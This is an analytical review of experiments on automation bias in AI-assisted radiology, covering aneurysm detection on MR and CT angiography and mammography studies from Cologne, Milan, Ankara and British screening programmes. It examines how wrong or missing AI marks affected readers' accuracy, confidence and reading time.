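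The extra time brought no clear gain in accuracy. The junior found 37 of the 47 aneurysms alone and 39 with AI, an increase in sensitivity from 78% to 83% that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). The senior found 41 (87%) in both conditions. Among the 63 healthy people, the junior reported a false aneurysm in 18 without AI and 20 with it. The senior reported none without AI and one with it.

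The junior's small net gain conceals larger changes in both directions. Di Noto and colleagues compared the two conditions with McNemar's test, which uses only the aneurysms that a reader found in one condition and missed in the other. Its statistic is

χ² = (c − b)² ÷ (b + c),

where c is the number found only with AI and b the number found only without it. Here c − b is 2, and a p value of 0.59 then implies that b + c is 14. The junior therefore found eight aneurysms only with AI and six only without it. By the same calculation, he changed his verdict on 20 of the 63 healthy people, 11 of them towards a false alarm and 9 away from one.

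Some of the six lost aneurysms may be omission errors, but a radiologist who reverses his verdict on almost a third of healthy people between two readings will also lose some aneurysms by chance. Two of the misses are more striking because of the aneurysms' size. With AI, the junior missed one of 7 mm and the senior one of 4 mm, although both had found these aneurysms when reading alone. Every aneurysm that either reader missed without AI was smaller than 3.1 mm. Di Noto and colleagues did not report whether the program had marked the two larger aneurysms. If it had not, the misses could be omission errors, but if it had, the readers disregarded a correct mark.

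They conclude that an aneurysm program should be at least as sensitive as a senior radiologist. This seems stricter than necessary. A program that finds 74% of aneurysms can still help a reader who finds 87%, if it marks some that the reader misses. In Bonn, the doctors' sensitivity rose when they used software that had marked only 69% of the aneurysms.

The readers also rated their confidence in each aneurysm they reported, from 1 to 10. These ratings did not differ significantly with and without AI, and Di Noto and colleagues infer that AI did not influence diagnostic certainty. But readers gave no rating for vessels they considered healthy, so the ratings could not have captured small doubts like those the false marks raised in Munich.

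### Why AI may save or cost time

An AI result can shorten the search by pointing to an aneurysm, but the reader also has to check the marks and rule out the false ones. Suppose checking the marks takes 20 seconds and the AI result shortens the rest of the reading by 20%. A reader who needs 200 seconds alone would then save 20 seconds, one who needs 100 would save nothing, and one who needs 60 would take 8 seconds longer. Slow readers have more to gain, and if a program makes many false marks, a reader has to be slower still to save any time.

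The three TOF-MRA experiments differed in several of these respects at once.

| | Munich | Bonn | Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| False marks per scan | 0.55 | 0.13 | 1.62 |
| Share of marks that were correct | 52% | 60% | 18% |
| Aneurysms marked | 100% | 69% | 74% |
| How readers saw the marks | Before the original images | Beside the images | In either order |
| Order of sessions | Balanced | AI always first | Balanced |
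| Effect on reading time | All three groups faster | Four readers faster, two slower | Both readers slower |

Di Noto and colleagues attribute the slowdown in Lausanne to the false marks and the extra copy of the scan. Both explanations are plausible, but the average times cannot show how much each contributed. An increase of 15 seconds would fit either 5 seconds for opening the extra images plus 6 seconds for each false mark, or 12 seconds plus 2 seconds for each mark. Comparing scans that had no marks with scans that had three or four would help separate the two effects, because the reader had to deal with the extra copy in both cases.

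The marks also appeared on a separate series in Munich and Bonn, yet most readers there became faster, so an extra series does not always slow readers down. The number of false marks does not explain the whole pattern either, since Munich had about four times as many per scan as Bonn, but its readers saved more time. The Bonn researchers found a similar discrepancy when they compared their results with those of Sohn and colleagues. Sohn's program made about as many false marks as mdbrain, but Sohn's readers reported more false aneurysms with AI, while the Bonn readers reported fewer.

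Reading speed without AI explains at most part of the pattern. The Munich groups, who saved the most time, were slower without AI than the doctors in Bonn and Lausanne. But in Bonn, the fastest and slowest readers both took longer with AI. All six used the same software, display and scans, so the readers' own habits probably mattered too. Checking the marks after a full search adds a step, while starting from the marks may shorten the search.

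The AI-first instruction and the five correct examples in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* may both have encouraged faster reading, whereas the Lausanne readers had only two practice cases and no information about the program's accuracy. No experiment varied the instruction or the examples alone. The balanced designs in Munich and Lausanne separate the effect of AI from that of practice, but the Bonn design does not.

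A study led by Liyong Zhuo at a hospital in Baoding, China, found that interpretation time fell by 37.2% with AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI Model Significantly Enhances CTA Workflow Efficiency and Detection for Cerebral Aneurysm*. The study included ten radiologists and scans from 484 patients who had undergone CT angiography, which shows blood vessels with X-rays and injected contrast. Sensitivity per aneurysm rose to 81.6% among radiologists with less than eight years of experience and to 83.5% among the others. The program could also generate reports automatically, so the time saved may not come only from faster searching.

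### Sham AI and randomised trials

Researchers can isolate the effect of the marks by giving some readers a placebo. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, trained a program to miss aneurysms while producing false alarms about as often as a working one. Twenty-eight radiologists from seven Chinese hospitals read CT angiograms of 300 patients, 50 of whom had aneurysms. The radiologists did not know which program had processed each case. The working program had a sensitivity of 96%, and the sham program found no aneurysms.

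Without AI, the radiologists detected aneurysms in 823 of 1,400 readings of affected patients. After seeing the sham program's suggestions, they changed 44 of these correct results (5.3%) and corrected 7 of the 577 misses, so their sensitivity fell by 2.6 percentage points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the sham program did not compromise performance, because the loss was small enough to meet their criterion for non-inferiority. But the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 1.4 to 3.8 points, so there probably was a small loss. These results are more direct evidence of omission errors than the Bonn or Lausanne totals, and they suggest that radiologists seldom abandon an aneurysm they have already found just because the software has not marked it.

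The same group designed a randomised trial around the sham program, described in *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They planned to enrol 6,450 patients and assign each patient's scan to the working or the sham program. A junior radiologist first reads the scan alone and records any aneurysms. The system then shows only suspected aneurysms that the radiologist has not reported, and a senior radiologist reviews the result. The workstation records reading times, and the researchers plan to compare radiologists with more and less than ten years of experience.

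This display should prevent one kind of omission error. Radiologists see nothing further about an aneurysm they have found, whether or not the program detected it, so they have no reason to withdraw the finding. Commission errors remain possible, but both programs produce false alarms at similar rates, so comparing the two groups will not show how many errors those alarms cause. The comparison also will not show whether AI saves time over reading without it, because every radiologist in the trial uses one of the two programs. It can show whether correct marks make a reading longer or shorter when the display and procedure stay the same. Tundra Space's *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a registry entry last updated in October 2025, lists December 2026 as the completion date.

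A planned follow-up trial does include reading without AI. Tundra Space's *Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trial of AI-Assisted CTA Detection for Intracranial Aneurysms* covers more than 14,400 outpatients at over 72 regional hospitals in China. All the hospitals start with ordinary reading and switch to AI in nine randomly assigned groups, one after another. Researchers can compare hospitals that have switched with those that have not, which helps separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period.

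## Wrong mammogram categories in Cologne and Milan

In the aneurysm experiments, the software marked places on a scan and left readers to judge what they saw there. Mammogram software can also suggest a BI-RADS category, which is itself a judgment about the image. Two experiments, one led from University Hospital Cologne and one from the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, tested what radiologists do when the suggested category is wrong. In both, radiologists at every level of experience often followed the wrong suggestion. The Milan radiologists followed it about half as often when a heatmap showed which parts of the image had influenced the program, but the heatmaps may not explain the whole difference.

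BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 mean that the radiologist sees no sign of cancer. Category 3 means that a finding is probably benign, and it usually leads to another examination a few months later. Category 4 means that the radiologist suspects cancer, and category 5 that she considers it very likely. Both usually lead to a biopsy. A change of one category can therefore make no difference to the patient, as between 1 and 2, or decide whether she has a biopsy, as between 3 and 4.

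### Twelve wrong suggestions in Cologne

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system whose suggestions the researchers controlled. The first ten mammograms, a training set, all came with the correct category, much as the Munich readers first saw five correct examples. Of the other 40, 12 came with an incorrect category.

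| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Mean bias score when the suggestion was too high | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The inexperienced radiologists correctly rated an average of only two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) news report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, but even they rated fewer than half correctly. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced radiologists but was surprised by the effect on the most experienced.

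The bias score in the last row measures how strongly the ratings leaned towards the wrong suggestion. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than moderately experienced (p = 0.044) and very experienced radiologists (p = 0.009). A category that is too high corresponds to a false mark on a normal vessel, and experience had an effect in the same direction in Munich. The Cologne researchers compared the groups directly, which Kim and colleagues did not.

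The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings. Dratsch and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, suggest that this may have made them more vulnerable to incorrect suggestions. That seems plausible, but the less confident radiologists also knew less about mammograms, and either trait could explain why they deferred to the program.

### What the drop in accuracy measures

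The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% may reflect more than the effect of wrong suggestions, because the two percentages come from different mammograms and the radiologists did not rate the same images without any suggestion. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone, wrong suggestions may have lowered it, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder or easier to classify than the rest.

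If, hypothetically, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of all the mammograms correctly without help, correct suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. But if they would have rated only 45% of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly, those suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by about 25 points. The difficulty of these 12 mammograms alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the very experienced radiologists would then have had to misjudge more than half of them without prompting. Still, the experiment gives no firm estimate of how many errors the wrong suggestions caused.

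The percentages help show whether the radiologists could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. When the suggestion was right, a correct rating matched it, so the inexperienced radiologists agreed with 79.7% of the right suggestions. When it was wrong, they gave an incorrect rating 80.2% of the time. Some of those ratings may also have differed from the suggestion, so they agreed with at most 80.2% of the wrong suggestions. They may therefore have accepted about four in five suggestions regardless of whether they were right. The very experienced radiologists agreed with 82.3% of the right suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones, so they must have recognised some of the errors.

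The three groups were almost equally accurate when the program's suggestions were correct, and differed noticeably only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that tested the program only on cases it got right could therefore wrongly conclude that experience no longer mattered.

Calling a category 2 mammogram a 1 counted as an error, although it would not affect the woman's care. The percentages therefore overstate how often radiologists made errors that would change a patient's treatment. They also depend on how far each wrong suggestion was from the correct category, because a radiologist can more easily reject a 5 than a 3 for a normal breast.

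The researchers also recorded reading times, which a figure in RSNA's press release averages over batches of ten mammograms. These averages can show whether radiologists sped up as they got used to the program. But after the training set, a batch could contain both right and wrong suggestions, so, as in Munich, the averages do not show how long radiologists spent on the wrong ones.

### Advice before and after the first opinion in Milan

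In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read the same 200 mammography examinations three times. They read without AI in the first phase, with a category suggested by AI in the second, and with the category and a heatmap in the third. AuntMinnieEurope's account of the study, *AI can mislead radiologists*, reports that the sessions were at least a month apart.

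The suggestions came from a working program, but the researchers shifted 30% of them by one category without telling the radiologists, aiming for errors that looked plausible. This affected 60 examinations, which gave 360 readings by the six radiologists in each AI phase, half of them AI-first and half AI-second.

Pesapane and colleagues counted automation bias in the AI-first readings when a radiologist followed the program's wrong category. This happened in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). In the AI-second readings, they counted what they call anchoring-related revision bias, in which a radiologist first gives the correct category and then changes it towards the program's wrong one. This happened in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

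"Anchoring" usually means something slightly different. *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Branch, Santana and Hegdé, 2022) describes it as starting from an initial judgment based on available information and adjusting it until one is satisfied. The typical error is to adjust too little. By that definition, a suggestion is an anchor when it comes first. A radiologist who has already formed an opinion would show anchoring by holding on to it too firmly, whereas the Milan researchers counted radiologists who gave up a correct opinion too easily. Their measure is therefore closer to a second form of automation bias.

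The Milan researchers recommend that radiologists first read without AI and record their impression, but their results give little support for this as a safeguard. Errors were almost as common in AI-second readings as in AI-first readings, and the comparison probably makes the AI-second readings look better than they were. The AI-first count can include errors that the radiologist would have made without AI, whereas the AI-second count includes only errors in which the radiologist abandoned a correct opinion. The AI-second readings also include cases in which the first opinion was already wrong. If the first opinion was correct in 80% of the 180 AI-second readings, or 144, radiologists abandoned 42% of their correct opinions.

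The veterinary radiologists in the dog X-ray experiment, by contrast, rarely changed an answer once they had recorded it. This may be because they were judging whether a finding was present, so changing an answer meant reversing it. In Milan, the altered suggestion was only one category away from the program's original, so a radiologist torn between categories 3 and 4 could accept it as a small correction.

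Less experienced radiologists made more of these errors in Milan too. With suggestions alone, the least experienced pair followed the wrong category in 41.7% of AI-first readings and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. The rates for abandoning a correct opinion were 38.3% and 28.3%. Each pair contributed 60 readings of each type, so in the AI-first readings they made 25 and 18 errors. Even if all the readings were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p ≈ 0.18), and with two radiologists per group, one unusually trusting radiologist could account for it. The Milan results agree with those from Cologne and Munich on the effect of experience but are only weak additional evidence for it.

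Half of the examinations showed cancer and 30% of the suggestions were altered, both far more than in ordinary screening, so Pesapane and colleagues do not present these rates as estimates for clinical practice.

### Whether the heatmaps reduced the errors

The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a method for image-recognition networks. These networks turn an image into a set of coarse maps, each showing where a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the network's score for a category depends on each map, weights the maps accordingly and adds them up. The regions that raised the score most appear in the brightest colours on top of the mammogram, but the heatmap doesn't show the radiologist why those regions raised it.

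Both kinds of error became about half as common in the heatmap phase.

| | Wrong category followed (AI-first) | Correct opinion abandoned (AI-second) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Suggestion with heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |
| Odds ratio calculated from these counts | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Adjusted odds ratio in the study | 0.56 | 0.61 |

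Automation bias fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%. On examinations with unaltered suggestions, diagnostic accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with suggestions and heatmaps.

However, the heatmap phase always came last. By then, the radiologists had read each examination twice and worked through 200 suggestions, 60 of which the researchers had altered. Some may have noticed that the program was often slightly wrong and begun to discount it. A month's gap makes individual mammograms harder to remember, but it does not erase a general impression that the program is unreliable. The researchers could have separated the effect of this distrust from that of the heatmaps by giving half of the radiologists the heatmaps in the second phase and withdrawing them in the third.

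The raw rates may also include AI-first cases in which a radiologist would have chosen the wrong category without any advice. If that was true of 10% of the cases in both phases, the suggestions caused errors in about 26% of readings without heatmaps and 8% with them, which would make the heatmaps more effective than the raw rates imply. If the radiologists' own reading improved between the phases, part of the reduction came from that improvement and not from a change in how they responded to AI. Each radiologist rated the same examinations without AI in the first phase, so the researchers could subtract the errors already present in those ratings. That would still not separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of practice with the program.

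The raw counts show a larger effect of heatmaps on automation bias than the adjusted model reported by AuntMinnieEurope. The odds of an error are the number of readings with the error divided by the number without it. For automation bias, the odds were 65 ÷ 115 ≈ 0.57 with suggestions alone and 32 ÷ 148 ≈ 0.22 with heatmaps, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.38. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.56. At the starting rate of 36.1%, that would reduce automation bias to about 24%, a fall of a third, compared with a fall of about half in the raw counts.

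Adjusting for differences between readers and cases usually moves an odds ratio further from 1, but here it moved closer. The model's 95% confidence interval is also surprisingly narrow. It runs from 0.44 to 0.71, while a simple calculation from the counts gives about 0.23 to 0.62, which is twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. Comparing the same readers on the same cases can narrow an interval, though hardly by that much. The model may have included more readings than the counts in the table, or defined the outcome differently. Both calculations favour the heatmap phase, but "roughly half" is less certain than the raw rates suggest.

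The heatmaps may also have been unusually helpful because the researchers created the errors by altering the suggested category after the program had analysed the image. If the heatmap still reflected the original analysis, it could contradict the altered category, for example by showing only weak activity next to a suggestion of 4. When a program really misjudges a mammogram, the misjudgment also affects its heatmap. A program that mistakes a harmless overlap of tissue for a tumour would probably highlight that overlap, which could make the error more convincing.

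Heatmaps do not prevent automation bias on their own. The purported AI system in Cologne also displayed one, which the radiologists could turn off, but wrong suggestions still had a large effect. In Milan, even the most experienced pair still made these errors in about one in six altered cases. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists may misread the colours, give too much weight to the program's apparent confidence or rely on shortcuts when they have little time.

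### Other tests of explanations

Some of the Cologne researchers also took part in a larger experiment on explanations. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 92 radiologists to groups in two studies of mammogram reading. In one study, the groups received different types and amounts of explanation for the AI's suggestions. Numerical explanations listed how much various features of the image had contributed to the suggestion. Heatmaps showed areas with a high probability of malignant tissue in red, a low probability in yellow and none in green.

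A senior radiologist had drawn these heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to look pathological. A Grad-CAM heatmap instead reflects a particular program's calculations, so a result for one kind may not hold for the other, even though both look much the same on the screen.

The heatmaps stayed hidden until the radiologist clicked a button. The researchers recorded how often each radiologist opened a heatmap, the time to the first click and how long the heatmap stayed open. These records help interpret reading times, since a radiologist who reads quickly and never opens the heatmap cannot have used it to check the suggestion. In Milan, the heatmaps appeared beside the recommendation in the third phase, and the error rates alone do not show how closely anyone examined them.

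Explanations can also improve average accuracy without making readers better at spotting errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment, led by Susanne Gaube of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, in which annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internists and emergency physicians but helped radiologists only slightly. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit among four radiologists who judged whether suspicious breast lesions were benign or malignant. If most of the advice is right, anything that makes it more persuasive will raise average accuracy. To find out whether an explanation reduces automation bias, researchers have to report the cases with wrong advice separately, as the Milan team did.

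### Residents' confidence and stage of training

The Cologne and Milan experiments counted an effect only if it changed the category a reader assigned. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) also measured readers' confidence in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Ten residents in Craiova, Romania, with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging, examined images of 223 breasts and gave each breast a category and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they reviewed the same images with their own earlier ratings and the output of BreastView, a commercial program that marks suspicious regions and grades suspicion as none, low, medium or high.

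The residents changed the category in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings, the confidence score in 19.2%, and at least one of the two in 24.3%. In 14.6% of readings, they changed only the confidence score, an effect that a study limited to categories would have missed. Confidence rose more often than it fell.

A change in confidence can affect care even when the category stays the same. A resident who feels surer of a category 2 may be less likely to ask a senior colleague to look at it. That is welcome if the program is right, but if it has missed a cancer, the resident's error is harder to catch. In Munich, false marks had the reverse effect on residents, raising small doubts about healthy vessels and leading to more follow-up scans.

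On balance, BreastView seems to have helped the Craiova residents. Two breast radiologists had agreed on a reference category for every breast. Of the cases they placed in category 4 or 5, the share that the residents also placed in one of those categories rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Agreement on the less suspicious cases remained stable. These figures measure agreement with the two radiologists rather than with biopsy results.

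The study cannot show how much of the change was due to AI, because Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that took a second look without the program. Residents who look at a difficult mammogram again after four weeks will revise some ratings anyway. However, the reminder of their earlier ratings may have discouraged changes. The program analysed only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents had tomosynthesis, a series of thin slices through the breast, so they sometimes had a good reason to disagree with the program.

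An experiment in Ankara avoided the main weakness of the Cologne comparison by testing the same cases with both right and wrong advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Cases with a correct estimate in one version of the questionnaire had a wrong one in the other, so differences in case difficulty could not produce the result.

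Each cell gives accuracy with a correct estimate, then with a wrong one. The ten advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| | Early-stage residents | Advanced residents |
|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS group | 57.3% → 38.7% | 88.0% → 85.3% |
| Recommended management, all cases | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Recommended management, malignant cases | 92.0% → 48.0% | 88.0% → 96.0% |

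The wrong estimates had a large effect on the early-stage residents and almost none on the advanced residents, who had evidently noticed the errors. When an estimate was wrong, the advanced residents' median confidence in it fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while that of the early-stage residents fell only from 4 to 3.

The Ankara residents had an easier task than the radiologists in Milan. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, which is hard to overlook, whereas the Milan suggestions were off by one category. They also read written descriptions instead of images. A resident who reads that a mass has an irregular shape and spiky edges only has to know what those features mean. On a real mammogram, the radiologist first has to see them, and a wrong suggestion can influence that step too. The finding that advanced residents were almost unaffected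 by wrong estimates therefore does not contradict the Cologne results, in which radiologists with far more experience often gave the wrong category.

### Showing when the software is uncertain

Dratsch proposed to RSNA that programs display the probability of each result so that radiologists know when to be cautious. He also suggested teaching radiologists how a program reaches its results and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Researchers presented a version of the first idea at RSNA's meeting in December 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes their program, which sorts mammograms into three zones. Positive AI results are considered reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and negative results are considered reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists are advised to rely on their own assessment.

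Mean sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones, although the article's summary gives the last figure as 93%. Negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are true, was 66.4% without AI, 71.1% with standard AI and 94.6% with the three zones. Specificity, positive predictive value and a measure of overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

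The low starting values point to a heavily enriched test set. In screening, where perhaps 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a sensitivity of 61.7% and a specificity of 75% would already give a negative predictive value of about 99.7%, so a gain of 28 percentage points would be impossible. The increase in sensitivity may matter more, but its size may depend on how the researchers counted mammograms in the uncertain zone. Leaving uncertain cases out of the calculation can make a program appear very sensitive. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that larger reader studies were still needed.

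The display could reduce automation bias if most of the program's errors fall in the uncertain zone, where radiologists know they have to decide for themselves. It offers no protection against errors in the two zones marked reliable. If a cancer lands in the rule-out zone, the radiologist sees a negative result marked as reliable and may look less carefully than with standard AI. Average sensitivity doesn't show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists accept wrong results in the two "reliable" zones with how often they accept the same results when the zones aren't shown.

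## Cancers the software did not mark: mammography experiments of 2004 and 2026

Every mammogram in the Cologne and Milan experiments came with a suggested category, but a program that only marks suspicious areas leaves many mammograms unmarked, and a few of those show cancer. Two British experiments tested how readers respond to such misses, one using an early detection program and the other a current one. In both, readers with the software recognised far fewer of the cancers it had missed than readers without it, although neither design can establish exactly how much of the difference the software caused.

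### Unmarked cancers in 2004

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied ImageChecker M1000, an older type of program known as computer-aided detection (CAD). It placed an average of about two marks per case. In an earlier trial, 50 British readers had examined 180 cases with and without it, and on average it had made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed.

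Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had missed 20 of the cancers, leaving nine unmarked and marking the other eleven only in the wrong place. Twenty readers from the trial read the cases with the program's marks printed on a paper copy. The researchers had told them to examine the films as usual before looking at the program's output.

These readers recalled so few of the women with cancer that the researchers wondered whether the cancers were too hard to see. To find out, they showed the same cases without marks to 19 other readers. The table gives the share of readings in which the reader recalled the woman for further tests.

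| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no mark (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked (12) | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no mark (18) | 6% | 12% |

The largest gap, 25 percentage points, was for the cancers without any mark. Six senior readers later reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was, and from their comments the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six cancers excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. The result rests on very few cases. A single cancer, which 16 of the 20 readers recalled, accounts for over 40% of the correct recalls of unmarked cancers with the software.

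The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers with the software also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers the program had correctly marked. In four of the rows, their odds of recalling a woman were roughly half those of the other group. If the same had been true for unmarked cancers, they would have recalled about 30% of the women with those cancers. They recalled 21%, so the missing marks seem to have had an additional effect, though smaller than the 25-point gap suggests.

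The software may have made the readers more reluctant to recall women. In the earlier trial, where the same people read with and without it, readers who were unsure about a healthy woman tended to move closer to "no recall" when they had the software's output. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that the readers took the absence of marks as reassurance.

The readers' earlier experience with the program gave them some reason to treat unmarked cases as healthy. In each of the trial's three test sets, one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers and 6 to 11 were healthy. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the program would perform worse. Some of them seem not to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because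 there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

Alberdi and colleagues describe two ways a missing mark could lead to an omission error. The reader might search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly and never see the cancer, or might see something suspicious and then decide it is harmless because the program has not marked it. A warning to search the whole image would address the first problem but might do little about the second. Recall decisions alone do not show which of the two occurred.

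### Weaker and stronger readers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, went back to the trial of 50 readers to see whether its average result concealed effects in opposite directions. They defined the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured each reader's skill, also without the software, as

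discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of recalling a cancer depended on its difficulty and the reader's skill, with and without the software.

With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers' sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or less than one additional cancer recalled per reader. The six most discriminating readers' sensitivity for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about two fewer cancers recalled per reader. A hidden loss of this kind would fit the limited benefit reported in population studies of the older software.

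The finding about the strongest readers is fragile. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the estimated effects, which makes a large difference easier to find. They also selected the six best of 50 readers by their results without the software, and some of those six had probably had a lucky session. The six found 40.4% of the difficult cancers without the software, while the other readers found 29.3%. If luck alone explained this lead, we would expect their detection rate to fall by about 11 percentage points in another session, with or without the software, which is well within the confidence interval for the measured loss. The researchers doubt that regression to the mean mattered much, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the p value for that correlation was 0.08.

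They also found no significant effect among the strongest readers when they analyzed cancers the program had marked correctly and those it had not separately. These results therefore don't establish that missing marks caused the loss on difficult cancers.

The analysis gives firmer evidence that the same cancers were difficult for both the program and the readers. The program marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. A radiologist who is unsure whether a faint density is a tumour is therefore more likely than usual to be looking at a cancer the program has missed, and the missing mark may lead the radiologist to dismiss it.

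### Ten NHS readers and a current program

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experienced readers still make omission errors with modern AI. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with an AI program from Lunit. The program scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or higher.

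The set contained 40 cancers, of which the program had correctly marked 26 and missed 14. Of the 20 cases without cancer, 14 had false marks and 6 had none. Biopsy results or three years of follow-up established which women had cancer.

The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p value of 0.002 for this drop, the lowest that an exact two-sided Wilcoxon test can produce with ten readers (2 ÷ 2¹⁰). That value requires a change in the same direction for all ten, so every reader probably missed more of these cancers with AI.

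The same people read in both conditions, so differences between groups of readers cannot explain the drop, although they might in the 2004 experiment. The order of the sessions might explain part of it, since everyone read without AI first. Practice should have improved the second reading, but the readers may also have become less willing to recall women in general. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together, and they did recall fewer women in the false-positive group too. The 26 correctly marked cancers offer a partial check, because a general reluctance should have reduced recalls there as well, unless the marks made up for it. A crossover design would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of session order more cleanly.

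The drop was also larger than in the Chinese sham-AI experiment, where radiologists withdrew only about 5% of the aneurysms they had already found when the program did not show them. Those radiologists recorded their own findings before seeing the program's output, whereas the NHS readers started each case from scratch in the second session. That difference could matter a great deal if missing marks mainly keep readers from finding a lesion and seldom make them give one up. But a cancer on a mammogram can be more ambiguous than an aneurysm, so the comparison is only suggestive.

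The 32-point drop shouldn't be applied directly to a screening clinic. Two-thirds of the women in the set had cancer, and the program had missed more than a third of the cancers. Readers who see many cancers may search more carefully than they do at work. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a Harvard researcher, notes that false-negative errors become more common as prevalence falls. According to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the readers also had little experience reading with AI. With daily use, they might have learned to distrust the program or come to rely on it more.

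### Why false marks went with fewer false alarms

For the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% (3 women correctly cleared) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by contrast, false marks made the least experienced readers more suspicious but did not change the most experienced readers' suspicion on average.

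One likely reason is the choice of cases. Without AI, the NHS readers already recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women, so the marks could add few false alarms but remove many. The aneurysm readers, by contrast, had rated most of the falsely marked vessels as certainly healthy when they read alone. With AI, the typical NHS reader improved but still recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women. Hall's article nevertheless concludes that these readers handled false marks well and maintained good specificity.

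The displayed scores may also have helped readers dismiss false marks. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with three false marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. A score of 35 might well reassure a reader worried about a dense patch, yet the case still counts as a false positive because the program displayed a mark.

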